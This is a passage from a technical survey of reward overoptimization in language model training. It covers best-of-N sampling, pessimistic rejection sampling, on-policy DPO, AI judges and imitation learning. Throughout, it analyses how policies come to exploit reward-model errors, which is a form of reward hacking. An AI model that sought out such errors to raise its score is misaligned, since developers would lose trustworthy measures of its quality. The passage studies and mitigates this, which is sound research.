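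The bound grows slowly with $N$, so a large $N$ looks safer than it is. The table also gives the coverage coefficient, which is $N^2/(2N-1)$ if no two answers tie. The last column is for a case where one answer in 10,000 exploits an error in the reward model and gets the top score.

| N | Bound on KL | Coverage coefficient | Chance of returning the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.3 | 0.04% |
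| 64 | 3.17 | 32 | 0.6% |
| 12,500 | 8.43 | 6,250 | 71% |

As N rises from 64 to 12,500, the largest value in Coste and colleagues' ensemble experiments, the KL bound less than triples while the coefficient grows almost 200-fold. The exploit will almost never appear in a single answer but will usually appear among 12,500.

Best-of-N is very efficient at raising the score itself. For a safety task and a summarization task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest average reward any policy could reach at a given KL divergence. Best-of-N came close to this limit, while PPO fell well short. But Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the method's effectiveness depends critically on the reward model.

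### What best-of-N can guarantee

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a team that included three of χPO's authors, worked out how much true reward best-of-N can lose. They compare it with a target policy $\pi^*$ whose coverage coefficient is $C$. As before, $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's answers, here for a single prompt, and rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and provided N is large enough relative to $C$, the loss is at most

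$$\frac{R\,C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The first term covers the risk that none of the N answers is as good as what the target policy would give, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term covers errors in the reward model. It grows with N because a larger sample is more likely to include rare answers, on which the reward model may be badly wrong.

With $R = 1$, $C = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the sum is 0.53 at N = 10, falls to 0.15 at N = 100 and rises to 1.0 at N = 10,000. Huang and colleagues also prove that a large N does lead to worse answers with some reward models, so the rise isn't just the result of a loose bound. The best N depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which vary from prompt to prompt and which the developer doesn't know.

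Even with the best N, the smallest loss that best-of-N can guarantee shrinks only as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the theoretical limit for any method is proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. If the reward model becomes ten times as accurate, the best-of-N guarantee improves by a factor of about 4.6 instead of 10. The gap arises because N sets both how widely the method searches and how heavily it relies on the reward model.

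Best-of-N does reach the limit, up to a logarithmic factor, under a stricter coverage condition, where no answer is more than a modest number of times as likely under the target policy as under the reference policy. Many problems with right and wrong answers meet this condition automatically. If the reference policy is right 20% of the time, a policy that keeps only its correct answers makes each of them five times as likely.

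### Pessimism by rejection sampling

To separate the two jobs, Huang and colleagues add a second setting, $\beta$, which controls the amount of pessimism. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the policy that maximizes the reward model's score minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence, the quantity behind χPO's penalty. This policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by the weight

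$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\hat r(y)$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is a threshold that makes the average weight equal to one. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw N answers from the reference policy and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the $\lambda$ that makes the average weight in the sample equal to one.
3. Draw answers one at a time and accept each with probability $w(y)/M$, where $M = (R-\lambda)/\beta$ is the largest weight any answer could have. Return the first one accepted.

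Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and 10% of the reference policy's answers score 0.8, 30% score 0.6 and 60% score 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.4 and the weights are 4, 2 and 0. The method returns an answer from the top group 40% of the time and from the middle group 60% of the time. If one answer in 10,000 also gets a score of 1 because of an error in the reward model, its weight is 6, and the method returns it about 0.06% of the time, however many answers it draws. Best-of-N with 12,500 samples would return it 71% of the time.

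Up to constants, the loss has the same three-term bound as under the chi-squared penalty in training. The bound holds once N exceeds roughly $R/\beta$ times a logarithm, and further samples can't push the loss above it. With $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, each term equals $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, which matches the limit. In the numerical example, the three terms total about 0.07, compared with 0.15 for best-of-N at its best. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method takes about 220 samples instead of 100. Rejection sampling from the KL-regularized policy would take far more, because its weights can be as large as $e^{R/\beta}$, or about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

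Huang and colleagues drew about 20,000 answers per question from several small models and scored them with four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the relative change in accuracy for one of the small models, Mistral-7B, compared with a single sampled answer. Both methods had a budget of 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
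|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| Armo-RM (8 billion) | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

Pessimism improved results with the weakest reward model but worsened them with the strongest. The comparison also gave pessimism an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ for it but didn't choose the best N for best-of-N. They report that the two methods perform similarly when N is well tuned, and they attribute this to the right-or-wrong rewards, for which their theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal. A small trial on open-ended chat was too noisy to distinguish the methods, so the case in which the theory predicts a clear advantage for pessimism remains largely untested.

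### Does average reward matter?

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that the earlier analysis judged best-of-N by the wrong measure. People compare answers and rarely score them, so Sriraman and Block measure quality by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer beats one from the reference policy. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misranks two typical answers. Under these definitions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared method can do worse by an arbitrarily large factor.

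The disagreement comes from a few answers with extreme rewards. If one answer has a reward of 100 and the others have a reward of 1, missing it greatly lowers average reward, but an answer with a reward of 2 would win just as many comparisons against the others. Win rate suits a chat assistant whose answers are all acceptable, but it is less suitable for safety because it counts a slightly worse answer and a catastrophic one equally.

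Best-of-N can still overoptimize under this measure. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers and returning a random one from the top $1/M$ by score. With 12,500 answers and M = 64, the choice is among the 196 highest-scoring answers. The chance of returning the exploit then stays near 0.6% as N grows. This method is much simpler than rejection sampling, but the developer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice where extra samples don't need to be safe.

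### Turning curiosity into caution

A chi-squared penalty treats equally rare answers with the same score alike, even if the reward model is reliable on some of them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead give each answer its own penalty, using an idea from curiosity methods. Those methods reward a learner for reaching situations where a predictor network makes large errors, because large errors suggest that the situation is new to it. Yu and colleagues penalize answers on which the predictor makes large errors.

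The method freezes the reward model and takes the features that one of its layers computes for an answer. A smaller network learns to predict these features on typical answers, which the language model wrote to GSM8K training questions. When choosing among new answers, the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward model's score for each answer. Training the predictor requires no human labels, and computing the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the answer.

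The tests used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the OASST reward model and up to 512 sampled answers per question. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any number of answers N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Accuracy (%) | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
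| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% gain on GSM8K, but this is a relative figure that compares the combined method's best accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. When both use N = 512, the gain is 9.6 points. The combined method's accuracy also falls 1.5 points from its peak, so the method greatly reduces overoptimization but doesn't fully eliminate it.

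The penalty works better with the reward model's features than with random ones. Random network distillation, a standard curiosity method, trains the predictor to match a network with random weights. With the penalty at 80% of the combined score, accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9% with random features and 81.0% with the reward model's features. Random features did not beat the reward model's own peak accuracy at any penalty strength. This fits the linear theory, in which the margin depends on the features that determine the reward, so novelty in irrelevant features should not increase the margin.

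Other results suggest that the penalty measures something different from the reward model's uncertainty. On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty did better alone than when combined with the reward, which would be surprising if it were only a margin of error for that reward. It seems to favour answers that look normal, which are more often correct on these tasks. Format may explain part of this. In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and also lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. On BIG-Bench Hard, where many questions are multiple-choice, the reward model's 1.7% accuracy is far below what guessing would achieve, so many of the answers it selected may have been unusable rather than badly reasoned.

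A valid margin would also shrink as the reward model was trained on more comparisons. This margin depends on how familiar the policy's answers are to the predictor, which is not trained on comparisons. Larger predictors matched the features more closely but gave slightly lower accuracy, because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well. Yu and colleagues prove that their penalty beats best-of-N in a linear setting, but under strong assumptions. The rationale for pessimism therefore carries over only partly, because the method lowers scores where the reward model is more likely to be wrong but does not ensure that larger errors receive larger penalties.

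### Adapting to the tail of the scores

Since pessimism helps with some reward models and hurts with others, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust it for each prompt. They rescale scores so that the maximum is 1 and look at how the best answers approach it. Their model says that the chance of a score within $u$ of the maximum is about $u^{1/\kappa}$. A large $\kappa$, which they call a heavy tail, means that many answers score close to the maximum. A small $\kappa$, or light tail, means that such answers are very rare. (This is a different sense from the one in Kwa and colleagues' work on catastrophic Goodhart, where a heavy tail meant that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve.)

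They estimate $\kappa$ with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extremes. It compares the gaps below the maximum for the top $K$ scores with the gap for the next score:

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}},$$

where $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th highest score and $K$ is about $\sqrt N$. Take 16 answers, so $K = 4$. If the top five scores are 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.84, the estimate is 1.73. If they are 0.55, 0.54, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, it is 0.06.

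The estimate determines $\alpha = 1 + \hat\kappa/(\hat\kappa+\kappa_0)$, where $\kappa_0$ is normally the median estimate across prompts. When $\alpha$ is near 1, an answer's weight grows exponentially with its score, as under a KL penalty. When $\alpha$ is near 2, the pessimistic end of the range, the weight grows only linearly. With $\kappa_0 = 0.1$, the two samples above give $\alpha$ = 1.95 and 1.38.

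Hsu and colleagues justify this with a bound on the loss. Pessimism works better when the tail is heavy, because optimistic exponential weights then shift a lot of probability toward top scores and amplify the reward model's errors. When the tail is light, pessimistic linear weights barely favour the rare top answers, so optimism works better. In tests with three language models on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH, and with a smaller model on instruction following, the adaptive method generally reached higher true rewards than fixed pessimism and avoided the decline that best-of-N shows as the number of samples grows.

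But we can't tell from the shape of the scores whether they are right. A single exploit that scores far above a sparse set of ordinary answers can look like a light tail, which makes the method more optimistic when, by the coverage argument, it should be cautious. The bound assumes the same average error for either kind of tail, so we can't infer the reward model's uncertainty from $\kappa$. The original rationale no longer supports using the rule to decide how pessimistic to be, though it still partly supports the rule's linear weights.

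The pessimistic end also differs from Huang and colleagues' method. Hsu and colleagues' formula makes weights proportional to $1 + \hat r/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is now the penalty strength, and has no threshold below which the weight is zero. In the earlier example, answers scoring 0.2 would still be returned at least 31% of the time, however weak the penalty. If their pessimistic baseline used this formula, this could help explain why it stopped improving so early. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule for $\alpha$ is a heuristic, and that the estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers and unreliable when the scores form several clusters.

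### Remaining assumptions and the cost of sampling

The rationale for pessimism applies more fully to InferenceTimePessimism than to any of the training methods. InferenceTimePessimism computes its weights with the formula used in the proof, its threshold is easy to estimate from samples, and it needs no training run, which would only approximate the target policy. The reference policy in its guarantee is the model that generates the candidates, whereas χPO's guarantee no longer holds when other models wrote the training data.

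The guarantee still assumes that the reward model's average error is small on this policy's answers to this prompt, but most developers use a reward model trained on other models' answers to other prompts. Sampling more answers can't measure that error, because it produces more scores without adding true labels. The best $\beta$ depends on the error and on the coverage of good answers, so a developer has to tune it on questions with trusted labels. A bias that affects common answers, such as a bias toward lists, makes $\varepsilon$ large and the guarantee weak.

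Sampling with a budget of 8,192 answers also means generating and scoring thousands of texts for every prompt, whereas training generates its samples only once. Rejection sampling can stop as soon as it accepts an answer, and a larger $\beta$ makes it stop sooner.

A reliable checker removes most of the need for pessimism. If a program can tell whether a proof is valid, $\varepsilon$ is zero and extra samples can only help. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 tries and a 99% chance in 500. Coverage then becomes the main limit, since selection cannot find an answer the model never produces. Checkers such as unit tests are only partly reliable, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong, and a larger search is more likely to find such a program.

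## On-policy data and online preference training

When the dataset is fixed, pessimism steers the policy away from answers that the data cover poorly. Developers can also collect more data on those answers. On-policy training samples answers from the policy as it changes, so the new data cover what the policy currently produces. How much this helps depends on who judges the new answers.

### Fresh answers and fresh judgements

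Researchers disagree about whether PPO counts as online, because "online" can refer either to fresh answers from the current policy or to fresh judgements of those answers. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "on-policy" only for training on the model's own answers, whatever the source of the feedback.

Suppose a prompt has three kinds of answer, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −1. The developer has 1,000 comparisons between A and B, but none that include C. The reward model correctly scores A at 0 and B at 1, but it extrapolates badly and scores C at 2, so training moves the policy toward C. The developer then samples 1,000 new answers, of which 900 are C, and scores them with the same reward model. Every C scores 2 again, so the new answers don't reveal the error, because the scores still depend only on the old comparisons.

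Now suppose the developer asks people to compare 100 of the C answers with B answers. The reward model predicts that people will choose C 73% of the time, but they choose it only about 12% of the time. After refitting, the reward model scores B about 2 points higher than C, with a standard error of 0.3, and C's score drops to about −1.

A judge can also add information that is not in the policy's dataset. A larger language model acting as judge does this, as does a reward model trained on other comparisons, but a reward model trained on the same dataset does not. The policy learns the preferences of such an outside judge, which may differ from people's.

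### From weekly human data to AI judges

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic refreshed its human data. Crowdworkers talked to a model and chose between two replies at each turn. The first batch came from early models, and the second from models that picked their best reply using an early preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model). For the third, the team retrained the preference model and the policy roughly every week, then had crowdworkers talk to the new policy.

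Their reasons were practical, since better models would produce better answers to compare and so fill in the upper end of the quality range. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model trained on an early model's mostly mediocre answers can become unreliable at high rewards. Crowdworkers preferred the models from the weekly process to those trained on the static dataset. Because the weekly process also had more data, the team ran controlled experiments with the amount of data and other settings held fixed.

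In another experiment, Bai and colleagues split their static dataset in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores were similar until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. This comparison can detect some overoptimization without new labels, but not errors that both halves of the data produce.

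Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) gave a reason closer to the theory of coverage. It said that collecting new comparisons as the model improved was crucial to keep the reward models "within distribution", meaning that they had been trained on the kinds of answers the current policy was giving.

Collecting human judgements this often is expensive. In 2024 Shangmin Guo and colleagues replaced the annotators with a language model judge. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), their method samples two answers from the current policy at each training step, has the judge pick the better one, and applies the DPO loss or a similar loss to the pair. Iterative DPO works in larger batches, generating and labelling a whole dataset before each round of training. In an early example, Pang and colleagues ran four rounds on school mathematics and used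 the known answers to label the data.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published an open recipe for this kind of training in *RLHF Workflow*, which also discusses the theory behind it. They couldn't afford human feedback in every round, so they replaced it with a preference model built from a variety of public datasets. Anthropic and Meta had already been collecting fresh judgements for practical reasons, so the theoretical rationale for doing so mostly came later. It still fits the practice well, because developers and theorists were both worried about reward errors on answers that the data don't cover.

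### How DPO can favour an unseen answer at no cost

Song and colleagues asked what fresh answers contribute when the judgements are old. Their main example has three answers. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, and people prefer A to B 80% of the time. The developer has unlimited comparisons of A and B. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is four times as large for A as for B. Both of these policies achieve that:

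| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Leaking | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.50 | infinite |

Halving the probabilities of A and B leaves their ratio unchanged, so the probability they lose can go to C without affecting the loss. More comparisons of A and B wouldn't prevent this.

Song and colleagues proved that the problem persists under a stricter requirement, where the policy's implicit reward for each of A and B must be within 0.01 of its true value, and a shift common to both is no longer ignored. Lowering both rewards by 0.01 still frees about 1% of the probability for C, and the KL divergence is infinite.

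RLHF only rescales the reference probabilities, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero, but real language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. If the reference policy gave C one time in a trillion, RLHF would arrive at the leaking policy only if the reward model scored C about 27 points above A at $\beta = 1$, or 2.7 points above A at $\beta = 0.1$. RLHF's protection therefore depends on limits to the reward model's scores, which developers often impose by clipping or normalizing them. If no score exceeds $R'$ in absolute value, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy from the reference policy is at most $2R'/\beta$.

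This leads to different guarantees for the two methods. If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's answers, the shortfall from the best policy is at most a constant times

$$C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for RLHF}.$$

$C_{\text{all}}$ is the largest ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that any policy could have on any answer, and $C_{\text{near}}$ is the largest among policies within the KL limit. Song and colleagues also prove that DPO needs all-policy coverage. But $C_{\text{near}}$ can still be enormous, and this weakness of the KL penalty motivated the chi-squared penalty. Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF can't have a useful single-policy guarantee for this reason.

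Moving probability to unseen answers can also improve the policy. In another of their examples, the features of B lie halfway between those of A and C, and the reference policy gives all three equally often. If people prefer B to A and the reward is linear in the features, C must be better still. Training on comparisons of A and B can then move the policy to, say, 9% A, 24% B and 67% C. The policy has improved even though B, the preferred answer in the data, has become less likely. DPO relies on the model's features to extrapolate in the right direction.

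### Adding fresh answers without labels

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the stored comparisons and adds a KL penalty measured on answers sampled from the current policy. If the policy starts to produce C, the samples include C and the penalty rises. Nobody has to judge these answers, and the method doesn't need a reward model.

The table shows results for summarizing Reddit posts, as averages over three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

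| Model size | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL | HyPO KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 26.0% to 28.4%, while HyPO raised it to 30.7%. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on summaries. Fresh answers therefore seem to help partly by making the KL penalty work as intended, which requires no new information about preferences.

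*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains why DPO's built-in penalty weakens during training. Let $\rho$ be the difference between $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ on the preferred answer and on the rejected one. Near the start of training, the DPO loss is approximately a constant, minus a multiple of $\rho$, plus a multiple of $\rho^2$. The squared term acts as a KL penalty if the answers come from the current policy. If they come from the reference policy, it acts as one only while the two policies are close. Later in training, it can push probability toward answers outside the data.

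To fix this, they weight each stored pair by how much more likely the current policy is to produce both answers than the reference policy was, and they cap extreme weights. In their experiments this reduced overoptimization, especially when $\beta$ was small, and it doesn't require sampling new answers. But the proof holds only if the reference policy can produce every answer that the trained policy can. In the three-answer example, no weighting of A and B would penalize C.

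### When each round improves the next

The theoretical guarantees are much stronger when the judgements are fresh as well as the answers. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple form of iterative DPO. In each round, the current policy generates $n$ pairs of answers, a judge labels them, and the developer fits a new policy to those pairs alone. The loss uses the original reference policy in every round.

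Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's parameters and those of the target policy after round $k$. The data from the next round cover the target better when this distance is small. If $C(r)$ is the worst coverage coefficient at distance $r$, then, leaving out constants and logarithms, the next distance satisfies

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n}.$$

If $C(r) = e^{2r}$, the simplest upper bound in the paper, and the starting distance is 3, then with $n = 100$ the distance falls to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11 over five rounds. Each update brings the policy closer to the target, which makes the next batch more informative, until the noise in a batch of that size prevents further gains. With $n = 40$, the first update leaves the policy at a distance of 3.2, slightly farther away than it started. The threshold in this example is about $n = 45$.

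All of an offline learner's data has the coverage of the starting policy. Under this simplified formula, it would need about 31,500 pairs to reach a distance of 0.11, compared with 500 for the five on-policy rounds. For a target distance $\varepsilon$, the offline requirement is at least proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is the starting coefficient. On-policy training needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ bounds the starting distance. It still needs more data in the first round if the starting policy has poor coverage, which methods with deliberate exploration try to avoid. Kim and colleagues suggest using larger batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

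The theorem assumes that the policy depends linearly on fixed features, that the target policy's answers vary in every direction of feature space, and that the judge's choices follow people's true preferences. If the judge is wrong, training converges to the judge's preferences instead.

Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter summarization policy for five on-policy rounds, using labels from a fixed 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. It improved steadily, whereas DPO with five passes through the first round's data got worse after the first pass. But the on-policy run also had five times as many distinct pairs. A fairer comparison would give the offline run the same number of pairs, all from the starting policy. On general chat, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, three on-policy rounds raised the length-adjusted win rate from 32.0% to 45.4%, while offline DPO reached 41.3%.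 Offline DPO did slightly better on tests of truthfulness and science questions. These results are consistent with the theory, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure coverage or look for the threshold in a language model.

### Rival explanations of the gap

Online training often beats offline training even when both start from the same labels, which the argument about fresh judgements can't explain. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) investigates the cause in a set-up like the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the data for four tasks. The offline method trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the labels. The online method used the same labels to train a proxy preference model, also with 770 million parameters, which then judged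 pairs of answers from the current policy. Both methods used the same loss, a variant of DPO's.

The online policies had higher peak win rates on all four tasks and generally did better at equal KL divergence. The researchers tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method, so tuning probably doesn't explain the gap. They then tested five explanations.

| Possible cause of the gap | Test | Result |
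|---|---|---|
| Online data are more varied | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them, and train offline on them | Little improvement on most tasks |
| Offline data contain worse answers | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting policy |
| The proxy judges pairs more accurately than a policy can | Compare each policy's accuracy as a judge with its win rate | The proxy is more accurate, but a policy's accuracy doesn't predict its win rate |
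| The loss compares answers | Train only on the better answer in each pair | The gap remains except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The policy is too small | Use policies of up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrows slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling them slightly did no harm, but shuffling them thoroughly removed most of the benefit. The policy apparently learns best from answers close to those it currently gives. In another test that supports this, offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting policy than when both came from later policies.

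This seems to count against Song and colleagues' explanation, since the shuffled data cover the online policy's answers. But the policy changes differently in an offline run and can still shift probability to answers that appear in neither dataset. When Tang and colleagues trained only on the better answer, which removes the incentive for this shift, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Coverage alone therefore doesn't explain the gap under DPO-style losses, but coverage combined with a poorly enforced KL penalty might.

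Tang and colleagues also found that the proxy became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data. New answers from a policy are useful for training, but a proxy trained on earlier data is least reliable on them.

### Is judging easier than writing?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the HyPO paper, questioned whether regularization was the main explanation. It started from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that neither fitting a reward model nor sampling from a policy can add information about preferences to a fixed dataset. It then proved that online and offline training have the same optimal policies, regardless of coverage or the number of comparisons, if every possible reward model corresponds to a possible policy and training finds the exact optimum.

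It doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' theorem. In the three-answer example, a reward model that scores C 27 points above A fits the comparisons of A and B perfectly, and RLHF with that model produces the leaking policy. Song and colleagues assume such scores don't occur, whereas Swamy and colleagues allow any score that the policy could represent.

In practice the equivalence fails. Swamy and colleagues trained small open models from the Pythia family to summarize posts. The online and offline runs both used DPO, with the same starting point, settings and number of steps. For the online run, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the original comparisons, and used the best and worst as a pair. Online training did clearly better. It even improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO on the same comparisons.

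Their explanation is that judging an answer can be simpler than producing one. In their example of a maze, judging a path only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every point. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that satisfies it. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens of the policy's own log-probabilities, so DPO has to learn the policy directly, which is harder.

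If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. For two-word summaries, which are nearly as simple to write as to judge, online training gained at most about one percentage point. In the other case, the reward was word overlap with a particular human summary. A perfect reward model would have to encode that summary, which could then be copied as the output, and online training gave no gain. In ordinary summarization, the gain stayed at 10 to 12 points as the amount of data varied. Reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

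Almost tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, so the benefit of online training probably doesn't come from easier optimization with more data. Online training also still helped when all the comparisons came from a single policy, so the benefit doesn't depend on a reward model's ability to learn from more varied data.

The two special cases have other possible explanations, though. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so offline data cover them better. In the word-overlap test, a reward model has no access to the human summary for a new prompt, and an inaccurate reward model would remove the gain under almost any theory. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others, and they experimented on one task. A stronger test would vary how hard answers are to judge while keeping coverage and reward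 accuracy the same.

Much of the theory of RLHF can't represent their explanation, that the advantage comes from judging being easier than writing, because it treats a whole answer as a single action. Under that simplification, a policy is just a rescaled table of rewards, so learning the policy is as hard as learning the rewards. The rationale for combining fresh answers with old judgements therefore only partly carries over. Fresh answers help to enforce the KL penalty, as Song and colleagues' proof requires, but the remaining gain may have a cause that the proof leaves out.

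### AI judges in repeated rounds

Recent recipes often mix the model's own answers with answers from elsewhere. For the second round of DPO in the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft generated answers with its own model and two versions of GPT-4, then had GPT-4o judge them. In *CAFE* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model serves as both the agent that searches for information and its critic. The developers alternate 100 steps of reinforcement learning with one round of preference training on pairs from fresh attempts, and repeat this five times, to keep the feedback matched to the current policy. They use a lower learning rate for the preference rounds so that these don't undo what the agent has learned about its task.

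Using the same AI judge in every round makes its consistent errors more serious. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of which pairs to label in online DPO, the judge weighs qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness but outputs only a 0 or a 1. Suppose such a judge gives long answers an unearned bonus of half a point. It would then prefer the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes but makes this preference clearer. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving the longer answer rather than the shorter one by $e^5$, or about 148.

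With a fixed reference policy, the ratio levels off at this value over further rounds. But some iterative methods penalize divergence from the previous round's policy instead. The bonus then compounds, and after two rounds the ratio is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Kim and colleagues point out that after $K$ such rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{K r/\beta}$, as if the developer had divided $\beta$ by $K$. Even with a correct reward, the policy eventually gives only the highest-scoring answer. In their chat experiments, a method of this type reached a length-adjusted win rate of 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the compounding was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%.

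A fixed reference limits the damage from a biased judge, but correcting the bias requires judgements from a better source. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tests a way to use fewer of these judgements. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes plans for alignment research experiments and also acts as the regular judge, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 gives written feedback to improve Haiku's judging. The researchers measure how many judgements they need from Opus to approach the results of training directly on its scores. Since Opus is also a language model, the policy can still learn Opus's consistent errors.

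## Interactive imitation learning and on-policy distillation

A model can also learn by imitating a stronger model, without comparisons or rewards. It can train on answers the stronger model wrote, or it can write its own answers and have the stronger model correct them. The argument for the second approach comes from imitation learning, a field that developed through work on robots and games.

### How small errors add up

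Suppose a program learns to drive by copying recordings of an expert. The expert stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings rarely show what to do at the edge of the road. A small mistake can put the program in a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make more mistakes.

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on how much worse the copier can do than the expert. If the copier disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps in the expert's own runs, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, then over $T$ steps the copier's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$. The $T$ is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil all the steps that follow.

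Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, which appeared at a conference in 2011, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert and train a policy to copy it.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each situation, and add these answers to the dataset.
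4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, then return to step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an excess cost of at most $uT\varepsilon$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon$ is the lowest error that any single policy could achieve on the situations the learners reached, and $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. $u$ is small when the expert can recover within a few steps. If mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic in $T$ again.

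The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 1$, and leaves out the constant. The last column gives the copier's expected cost if it never recovers from its first mistake.

| Steps | Highest possible cost | Copying bound, $T^2\varepsilon$ | DAgger bound, $uT\varepsilon$ | Cost without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 250 | 0.5 | 107 |
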